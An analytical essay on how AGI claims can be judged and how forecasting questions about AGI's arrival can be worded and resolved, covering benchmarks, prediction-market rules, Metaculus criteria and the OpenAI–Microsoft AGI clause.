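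The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring that. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21 percent for Astra and 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's own later model.

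On this evidence, neither Astra nor the later model meets the charter's definition. The index is lenient in one respect, because it counts matching the professional as a success, while the charter requires AI to do better. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its figure for Astra deserves some caution, but the true figure would have to be more than twice as high to change the verdict. OpenAI could have offered its own figure, but its launch tables included neither the index nor GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks. They did include other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4 percent.

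The index samples only work that freelancers can do remotely. If such work made up 40 percent of all paid work by value, a system that outperformed people at every remote job but no physical one would still fall short of "most". A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the definition includes physical work such as cooking, nursing and plumbing before concluding much from even a score of 100 percent.

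What counts as "economically valuable" also changes. Johnson points out that it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. When software does a job very cheaply, that job stops being a large part of the economy. AI could therefore take over one kind of work after another and still be unable to do most of the work that people pay well for.

The charter's definition is vague about borderline cases, but the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. That increase should lead forecasters to expect AI to meet the definition sooner, even without Brockman's and Huang's statements.

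### Learning new skills as efficiently as people

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player into an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a few controls and no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, then get through at least six increasingly difficult levels. Every advanced model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026).

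Six months later Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test setup and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long sessions. The gap was wider when Astra used little reasoning: it scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98.0 percent with the other.

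The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models because the standard harness is the same for every company's model. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But human players remember why they made their last move, so a model is at a disadvantage when the harness discards its reasoning. The foundation's own definition refers to "a system's ability", and the memory features are part of the system that OpenAI sells. The 99.9 percent score is therefore the fairer measure of what the product can learn.

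Using OpenAI's features, Astra took fewer actions than the typical human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figure is the median among people who finished the level, and excluding those who gave up does not bias the comparison in Astra's favor. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and says it was wrong.

Even so, the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The definition's phrase "any skill a human can" covers far more than small games with fixed rules and a definite end, so passing ARC-AGI-3 is only one of the requirements for meeting it.

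Efficiency also depends on what one counts. Astra used few actions within each game, but its run cost nearly $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Astra is much less efficient than a person if that reading counts as practice, but the comparison is closer if it counts as the equivalent of evolution and schooling.

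A forecaster should also prefer the foundation's figures to the company's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered scores. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, though most did not.

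### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of ten listed tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Going by the stakes alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 91 percent chance of winning.

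| Level | Tasks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; answer searching questions about a new novel; write newspaper-quality obituaries without inventing facts; quickly learn almost any new video game | ARC-AGI-3 bears on the games. OpenAI's launch tables have no test of the other three. |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Customers praise Astra's legal work and code, but praise is not a test of reliability. |
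| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong for the proofs and arguable for the discoveries. |

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That was harsh even then, and the evidence against it has since grown. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the kind of work the last task requires, although the bet asks for success on all of 20 papers from different fields. The Riemann hypothesis result counts as a discovery of the highest rank if the judges accept mathematics as science and consider the human contribution small enough.

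Much of the list remains unproven because nobody has run the trials, not because a system has failed them. The bet allows for this by having the judges ask whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the system.

The scoring rule is stricter than it looks, because a system that matched ordinary adults and experts at everything on the list would score only six. To reach eight, it must also do two of the four tasks that only the most accomplished people can do. If the judges rejected the books and screenplays, AI would have to succeed at all eight other tasks. If each had an 85 percent chance of success and the tasks were independent, the chance of eight successes would be 0.85⁸, or 27 percent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the same judges decide every task and a lenient panel would be lenient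 on all of them.

The list does not yet give a verdict on Astra itself, because the bet concerns AI systems in general and the most impressive results do not all belong to one model. The AGI Society notes that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model found the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while Astra formalized and verified it. Someone who credits Astra with everything that AI did in the autumn of 2026 is judging several models together, including one that nobody can buy.

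### How this differs from a disputed experiment

Further experiments settled the argument over LK-99 for nearly everyone by showing that it was an insulator. Further tests of Astra will show more exactly what it can do, but they cannot establish whether the charter's definition of AGI or Chollet's is the right one to use. Replication would also add little, because independent testers at the ARC Prize Foundation obtained the 99.9 percent score themselves, and the dispute is about what that score means.

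AI systems also improve unevenly across tasks. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, but it could complete only about a fifth of the freelance projects to a professional standard. A material either loses all its electrical resistance below some temperature or it doesn't, whereas an AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Any date for the arrival of AGI therefore depends on which abilities are required.

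The most awkward difference is that people may later change their minds about an AGI claim without learning anything new about the system. LK-99 will still be an insulator whatever anyone decides. But if most people in 2030 use "AGI" for systems that can learn unfamiliar tasks and operate a computer, they may well say AGI arrived in September 2026. Brockman anticipated this when he spoke of looking back in a couple of years. The Wright brothers also had to wait for recognition, but the doubters of 1906 lacked evidence about the flights, and nobody had to redefine flying before accepting them.

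For this reason, the success rate of earlier AGI claims is a poor starting point. Laplace's formula does not fit these cases, because the outcome of each depends on the definition of AGI, and each claim concerns a more capable system than the last. All the claims about language models were true under the 2023 definition and false under the charter's.

A forecaster can still give a useful answer by assigning a probability to each definition. For Astra, these might reasonably be 95 percent for Agüera y Arcas's version of generality, 30 percent for learning any skill as efficiently as a person, and 2 percent for outperforming people at most paid work. These figures are judgements, but they are more useful than a single probability for "AGI", because someone planning for job losses needs the third and can ignore the first.

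### Who moves the threshold?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, and history supports the accusation. Musser describes how researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots. More recently, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented the results of 458 human players with the statement "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, Astra had outplayed most of them, and ARC Prize was designing its next test.

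*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, makes this case. It argues that critics now demand superintelligence, and that Marcus switched to his ten tasks after helping to write a more modest definition. The first charge has some merit, since almost no one can write a Pulitzer-quality book. The second is unfair, because Marcus published the ten tasks 20 months before Astra existed.

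Forrester says it defined AGI in August 2025 and that Astra now meets that definition. It deserves credit for setting the criteria in advance, but it applied them loosely. Its definition requires software to act autonomously across different domains, while its first stage, "competent AGI", allows close supervision within a single domain. Forrester also says that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria, and calls the third, collaboration, "the thin leg". Forrester sells advice on preparing for AGI, which gives it a reason to judge generously.

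Critics respond that people who claim AGI has arrived weaken the definition of AGI. Fortune recalls that OpenAI once described AGI as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. By September 2026, OpenAI's president was letting readers decide whether AGI had arrived, and the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft. Huang defined AGI in terms of a billion-dollar company in March and "many tasks" in August, then gave no definition in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers also complained that Astra's record scores depended heavily on tuning the prompts.

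Changing a test after a system passes it can be fair. Nobody knows exactly what makes human intelligence flexible, so people choose tests by guessing which tasks require that flexibility. If a system passes one but still can't finish an ordinary freelance project, it may be reasonable to conclude that the guess was wrong. Walsh thinks there will never be a single test of AGI. But if a critic rejects every test after a machine passes it and never names a set of results that would be enough, evidence can't change the critic's view.

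Checking the dates on the documents is a fair way to judge both sides. Someone who sets a threshold before seeing the result may put it in the wrong place, but can't have chosen it to suit the result. Before Astra took the foundation's test, the foundation had warned against treating it as proof, so it didn't invent its caution in September as an excuse. Marcus and Brundage committed themselves in writing, with money at stake and judges to decide the outcome. OpenAI already had a standard in its charter, and Brockman could have announced that Astra met it or explained why the company now preferred another.

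## Writing a question on AGI's arrival that can be settled

Nobody can settle "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" as it stands, because it doesn't define AGI or specify who would apply the definition. Writers of forecasting questions have mostly replaced it with something easier to check.

| The question asks about | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A company's announcement | What the company chooses to say | The company exaggerates, or keeps quiet about a system that qualifies |
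| A fixed set of tests | Performance on tasks chosen in advance | A system passes without being general, or one neglected task holds up the question for years |
| Expert judgement | What the people on a panel believe | The panel is too small, has an interest in the answer, or changes its idea of AGI |

### What counts as an announcement

Polymarket's contract resolves yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules and grades them C for clarity. The rules make official information from OpenAI the primary source and add a consensus of credible reporting, but give no way to decide if the two conflict. ClearMarket notes that only approved accounts may propose an outcome for this contract, which makes the process less open than Polymarket's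 general procedure.

The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare reproduces the single-sentence rule for Kalshi's contract on OpenAI in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The contract resolves yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source for settling it.

Kalshi worded its contract on whether any company will achieve AGI more carefully. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count, and neither do announcements made before Kalshi issued the contract. The rules are much looser about who can make the claim. A start-up could settle the contract with a press release, because any private company qualifies if at least two of the listed news organizations have covered its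 funding or profile.

Applied literally to the statements of September 2026, the rules give roughly these answers:

| Statement | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Arguable, probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably no | Probably no | No |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team" | No | No | Probably no |
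| OpenAI's launch post, which did not declare AGI | No | No | No |

The top left cell is the hard one to settle. Brockman is OpenAI's president and was briefing reporters on a product launch, so he was surely an official representative. Several headlines reported that he said AGI was here, and a trader could call that a consensus of credible reporting. But he presented the claim as a personal view and avoided calling it a formal declaration. Live Science reported that he also told reporters people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

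Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called this a historical claim rather than an official declaration that OpenAI had built AGI. That is the better reading, because companies don't usually leave people to work out later whether they have announced something. A president's personal opinion therefore shouldn't count, but Polymarket's rules lack the one sentence that could have excluded it.

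Huang's post fails for a simpler reason. He does not represent OpenAI, and he did not say that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

The Polymarket contract, with a deadline of 31 December 2026, stood at 12 percent on 3 June 2026, and Kalshi's contract on OpenAI had been at 15 percent for the same deadline that spring. Kalshi's prices were 26 percent for an announcement before 2028 and 44 percent for one before 2030. All these prices predate Brockman's statement, so they don't show how traders interpreted it. The 2026 contracts will resolve yes only if the September statements qualify or OpenAI says something plainer by the deadline.

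The Polymarket price also reflected very little trading. Struct, a site that tracks trades, showed 504 traders and a total volume of $78,000 in June, and none of the 25 latest trades was worth more than $104. Prices moved between 11.5 and 13 cents. A three-point difference between Polymarket and Kalshi means little in a market that small.

### Why these prices forecast speech

The probability of an announcement depends on what OpenAI would say if it had AGI and what it would say if it didn't:

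chance of an announcement = chance of AGI × chance OpenAI announces it + chance of no AGI × chance OpenAI announces it anyway

Suppose a contract pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI by the deadline. One trader thinks there is a 4 percent chance of AGI by then, and a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would announce it if it were real and 10 percent if it weren't. To this trader, the contract is worth 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 12 cents. Another trader thinks there is a 47 percent chance of AGI but expects OpenAI's lawyers to be cautious, and so puts the chance of an announcement at 20 percent if AGI is real and 5 percent if it isn't. This trader also values the contract at about 12 cents, so the two have no reason to trade with each other even though they disagree widely about AGI.

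The Information reported in late 2025 that prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied an 11 to 15 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Both prices were still in that range the following spring and early summer, although AI systems had improved a great deal by then. Traders on Manifold, who were asked about AGI itself rather than an announcement, thought it equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

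Earlier announcement questions were easy to settle because OpenAI hadn't said anything close to the required words. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and lists the answer as no. A 2025 version of the Polymarket contract had identical wording apart from the date, and "yes" cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades Struct shows. The answer to the GPT-5 question would also have been no if GPT-5 had been AGI and OpenAI hadn't said so.

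A high price needs the same caution. Kalshi's any-company contract stood at 64 percent for an announcement before 2029, 71 percent before 2030 and 73 percent before 2031. Those prices imply that if no company has announced AGI before 2029, the chance of an announcement that year is 19 percent. The equivalent chance for 2030 is about 7 percent. A forecaster who expects AI to keep improving would hardly expect the chance of AGI to fall like that. The prices make more sense as a forecast of when some company will find it worthwhile to claim AGI, though thin trading could also explain them.

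A question about whether someone will announce AGI is useful to people who care about the announcement itself, such as investors or anyone with a contract that depends on it. For everyone else, it needs to be paired with a question about what the systems can do.

### The 2020 question and its four tests

In January 2020, the Metaculus user Anthony tried to define a modest form of AGI by tests alone in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system had to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could supposedly pass easily. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the full rules.

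**Conversation.** The system must reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The contest has ended, so someone would have to decide what counts as an equivalent test. In a test that traders discuss on Manifold's *AGI When?*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

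**Common sense.** The system must score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection. Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy.

**School mathematics.** The system must reach the 75th percentile (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data can include at most nine SAT exams. Current models are far better at mathematics than this requires, but they learn from huge collections of web pages, and their makers don't list the exams in them. Taken literally, the limit on exams could disqualify a system even if it had proved a famous theorem.

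The system must learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, using only the screen and the standard controls. It must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe objects in the game. This excludes a set of specialized programs joined together to pass the tests.

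### How an Atari game came to hold up the question

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a program that learns by trial and error because it gives few rewards. The player has to get past several hazards before scoring, and random moves almost never do that. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark, including this one. But Agent57 had practised for far more than 100 hours and could only play Atari games.

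Even a simpler forecast about Atari games was hard to settle. Grace (*Atari early*, 2020) thought Agent57 had probably fulfilled a prediction from a 2016 survey about AI outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. She still had to consider whether the human baseline was as good as a professional tester, whether the program had used knowledge of particular games, and whether 57 games could represent all Atari games.

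Language models then improved at the other three tests, while hardly anyone trained them on the game. By early 2025, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described the game as the only criterion left and considered the question "resolved in spirit". Its author built a simpler platform game and tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, on it. Operator worked out the hazards and the grappling hook but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself moving upwards. It finished after several hints, which was decent evidence that it could learn from advice, but finishing a simplified game with help falls far short of getting through 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

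A year later Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, made a similar count. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that AI had met three of the four criteria, all but the Atari game. The question requires a single system to meet all four, but he credited the conversation test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. His count shows how easily people relax a rule when they already believe the answer, although a current model could probably pass all three tests by itself.

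Joey Krug's run of the game with Astra in September 2026 made it matter whether the game may pause while the model thinks, a detail that had been neglected. The rules allow the "equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play", which can be read either way.

Pauses could be allowed if "equivalent" means that a program may practise faster or slower than a person, as long as it gets no more than 100 hours of experience inside the game. Time spent thinking with the game stopped would then not count towards the limit. But a person playing in real time has to jump while the skull is rolling towards them, which is a reason not to allow pauses. The original Atari console also had no pause button, so stopping the game arguably goes beyond the standard controls.

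Whether a 100-hour limit counts game time or real time can decide the result. Suppose a model thinks for 10 seconds before each move, and each move takes a quarter of a second of game time. If the limit counts game time, the model can make 1.44 million moves, but it will spend 4,000 hours thinking about them. If the limit counts real time, the model can make only about 35,000 moves, which is less than two and a half hours of play.

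A second doubt is what counts as learning the game, since a model that has read walkthroughs online may know where the keys are before it starts. The question limits how many past SAT exams can be in the training data but has no such rule for material about the game.

### Where the two Metaculus questions stand

Metaculus still listed the weak question and a stricter one about "general AI" as open in the second half of 2026. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the weak question's median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without a resolution. Later medians come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the ranges cover the middle half of the forecast.

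| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 or early 2025 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |

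The median date forecast on Metaculus's weak AGI question slipped by 18 months between late 2024 and earlier in 2026. AI was improving quickly then, so the delay probably reflects doubts about the Atari test and how Metaculus would apply the rules. A reader who saw only the question's title could have concluded that progress had slowed.

The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the decision comes much later. If judges agreed in 2028 that Astra had met all four criteria, the answer could be a date in 2026. So a forecaster can reasonably leave some probability on dates that have already passed.

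These problems may also affect other forecasts. Metaculus also asks how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast is 28. If that interval starts when the weak AGI question resolves, a delay caused by an Atari game would shorten it even if AI improved at the same rate.

The stricter question avoids the Atari game and has obstacles of its own. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria:

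- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, with suitable robotic hardware
- average 90 percent across the subjects of a large set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in each
- solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

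A chatbot can't pass on language skills alone, because the model car requires vision and dexterity. But the car is one demonstration of one task, and a robot that can build it may be unable to do kitchen work. The exam questions also have a fixed answer key, so a system would lose marks for correct answers wherever the key is wrong.

Both questions can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the criteria, so a company's announcement can settle a question that is otherwise based on tests. But Brockman's statements wouldn't qualify, because he did not claim that Astra could do the specific things on either list.

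Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that settles the stricter question will deserve to be called AGI. Bettors put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent. Only a handful of people had bet, and the market's creator will decide the answer by how he feels about the system, so the figure is little more than an opinion. The worry is still reasonable, but while each added test makes a false yes less likely, it also adds something that could prevent the question from being settled.

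### Asking experts to judge

A panel can recognize that a test has become obsolete, or that a system passed only because its makers prepared it for that test. If people dispute whether a system qualifies under Metaculus's weak question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decides by majority vote. A similar committee can settle the stricter question even without a demonstration.

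A committee that serves a single question costs little to run, and its members can know the rules well. But three people are a small sample of expert opinion. If 40 percent of experts thought a system was AGI, a majority of three experts chosen at random would vote yes 35 percent of the time. With 15 members, the figure falls to 21 percent. If the question's author picks like-minded colleagues, the risk of an unrepresentative verdict is higher than either figure suggests.

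A standing resolution council answers many questions over several years. Its members could estimate quantities that no official source publishes, such as the share of paid work AI has automated. Forecasters can learn from the council's earlier decisions how it interprets vague terms. But the council needs continuing funding, and its members may change their standards or leave. One mistaken view can also affect every question it handles, and a forecaster who knows the members may do well by predicting their decisions instead of AI progress.

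Vague references to experts are worse than either arrangement. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement from "industry experts" but did not specify which ones or how many. One trader refused to bet because they considered people in the industry biased. AI company employees can profit from a yes, and known critics of the industry may be reluctant to concede that weak AGI has arrived.

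In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the bet's rules, judges conduct long interviews by text with computers and human volunteers, and a computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell it from the humans.

In an adversarial version of such a test, the judges try to expose the machine and the volunteers try to show that they are human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, but that result doesn't meet this standard. A trader on Manifold pointed out that judges who pick the machine as the human more than half the time would do better by tossing a coin, so these judges were not very good at the task.

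Passing a hard version of the Turing test would be strong evidence of broad ability, because a judge can ask about anything. Failing is much weaker evidence that a system lacks that ability. It could give itself away by answering too quickly or knowing too much, and companies have little reason to train a model to lie about being human for hours. One trader thought this almost guaranteed that Kurzweil would lose under the bet's literal terms. Kapor could reply that he bet on that difficulty, since imitating a person was always meant to require more than intelligence. Either man could concede before anyone runs the test, and whoever resolves a market tied to the bet would then have to decide whether a concession counts.

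### Rewriting "Will AGI arrive by 2030?"

The first step, before defining AGI, is to set an exact deadline, because "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Metaculus's stricter question has a median forecast of 8 November 2030, which puts the probability below 50 percent on the first reading and just above 50 percent on the second. The questions below use the end of 31 December 2030 as the deadline.

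| Question | Who settles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement.** Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX publish a signed company statement that it has built AGI? Interviews, personal opinions and phrases such as "AGI era" don't count. | A named administrator, using only the companies' websites and regulatory filings | Whether the claim is true, and any company that builds AGI and doesn't call it that |
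| **Remote work.** Will one AI system, without human help, match or beat the professional on at least 90 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index? | The index's maintainers, on projects they have not published | Physical work, and jobs that depend on long relationships or legal responsibility |
| **Learning.** Will one system finish at least 16 of 20 video games released after its training ended, in no more playing time than the median first-time human player needs? | A testing body with no financial stake, which runs the games without pauses and supplies only the screen and standard controls | Skills that take months to learn, and anything without clear rules or an end |
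| **Physical work.** Will one system, using any commercially sold robot, cook a set meal, clean up and assemble a piece of furniture in eight of ten homes it has not seen before? | The same testing body, with the tasks drawn by lot on the day | Cost, and skilled physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing |
| **Judgement.** What share of a 15-member panel will agree that AI can do, without help, at least 90 percent of the tasks in most occupations? | Members named in advance, with their financial interests published, who vote in January 2031 | Whether the panel is right, and whether employers actually use the systems |

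Other thresholds are also defensible. A 50 percent threshold on the Remote Labor Index would be closer to "most" in OpenAI's charter, but the best score is already above 40 percent, so a question with that threshold would probably resolve long before 2030. Asking separately about 50, 75 and 90 percent would be more informative than arguing over which one means AGI.

The learning question is meant to fix the faults of the Montezuma's Revenge test. Using new games makes it much less likely that the training data includes walkthroughs, and banning pauses removes doubt about thinking time. The human comparison also needs to be specified in advance. For its own games, ARC Prize recruited members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability, and the comparison group here should be recruited the same way. A median of finishing times would leave out people who give up, so the rules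 should count them as slower than everyone who finishes.

The judgement question resolves to a percentage because a vote of 8 to 7 is hardly different from one of 7 to 8, but a yes-or-no question would give them opposite answers. The panel's definition concerns what AI can do, so members don't have to guess how quickly companies will reorganize.

All five questions also need rules for practical problems. A demonstration should have to take place by the deadline, with results published within the next 90 days. If the index closes or the testing body loses its funding, a named substitute should take over. If there is no substitute, the question should be annulled, because resolving it "no" would treat a missing test as a failed one. A question that asks for a year should have a separate answer for "after 2030 or never". On Manifold's *AGI When?* a trader who had bet heavily on dates after 2025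 realized he didn't know what would happen to his money if AGI came after the last year on the list.

A forecaster can't combine the five answers into a probability of AGI without first deciding how much each one matters. Anyone who must publish a single figure should print the chosen question beside it.

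## Settling a disputed AGI question

Even a carefully worded AGI question can end in a dispute, so the rules should specify who decides, what evidence they may use, how long they may wait, which date they record and whether anyone can correct them. OpenAI and Microsoft left several of these points open in their contract, although billions of dollars depended on the answer.

### Who decides: the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

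When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would declare when that had happened, and the only public definition of AGI was the one in its charter.

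In 2019 this arrangement probably suited both companies. OpenAI needed money for computing and could promise not to give an investor control of AGI, while Microsoft got products to sell in the meantime. But as those products became more valuable, OpenAI stood to gain more from declaring AGI, and the charter's definition was vague enough to dispute.

A 2023 agreement made an early declaration harder. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would be treated as having reached AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The condition protected Microsoft from losing its rights before its investment had paid off. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that OpenAI was far from the threshold, since it did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

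The documents referred to the *ability* to generate the profits, which Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* shortened to systems "generating $100 billion in profits". A resolver could check actual profits in audited accounts, but would have to judge ability from a forecast of future sales, and the two companies had good reason to produce different forecasts. The threshold could also exclude a system that outperformed people at most work, if competition kept its price low.

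By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company, and it and Microsoft were renegotiating Microsoft's equity, exclusive cloud rights and 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI (2025) announced the resulting agreement in October 2025, which included an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft supported the restructuring and received a stake of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI.

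OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, but it still had reason to want the panel to agree that it had. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access had not already ended in 2030. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would keep an extra $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue. Microsoft would lose that $2 billion, although its 27 percent stake in OpenAI would gain perhaps $540 million in value. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the panel, what evidence the panel would see, how long it could take or whether either side could appeal.

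In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they made both irrelevant. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

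Both sides stood to gain from dropping the AGI clause. OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud provider, which mattered because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in the company. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

Fixed dates removed the need for a resolver to decide whether AGI had arrived. People writing contracts can often use them too, because they care about money or access rather than AGI itself. Forecasters should also consider this change when reading OpenAI's September 2026 statements about GPT-6 Astra. By then, declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI nothing under the contract, so the company had one less motive to exaggerate and one less reason to choose its words carefully.

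### When the question's author disappears

A Manifold user called RemNi created markets on whether AGI would arrive before each year from 2026 to 2048. RemNi defined AGI as a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a person can, and can "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The plan was to follow the general consensus on what AGI means and add a list of criteria later. By mid-March 2025 RemNi had deleted the account, leaving more than 300 traders in the 2026 market without anyone to interpret it.

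The traders and moderators discussed several replacements in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*:

| Proposed test | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A long adversarial Turing test with expert judges | A prominent Manifold market already used one | AI companies train models not to deceive people, so AGI might fail it |
| A "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner | It tests a whole job, including planning | A system might do the job without learning from experience |
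| Metaculus's stricter AGI question | It has detailed rules | It does not test long-term autonomy |
| The original wording | People had bet on it | Nobody agreed whether a model that keeps extensive notes is learning |

The moderator who led the discussion, dreev, disclosed that he was betting heavily on no. He expected the remote-worker test to be harder to pass than the Turing test, so choosing it would have helped his own bets. He leaned towards the Turing test partly to avoid being accused of self-interest, but many traders objected. Some had apparently bet on no because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test. His disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest. One commenter asked for moderators with no bets in these or related markets, since traders were already betting on which criteria would replace the old ones.

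Cancelling the markets was another possibility. Under Manifold's guidance for unclear criteria, moderators should first try to reach the creator, and may wait a couple of months. After that, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation, or the market resolves N/A, which reverses every trade. A trader objected that cancelling could take back profits people had made years earlier.

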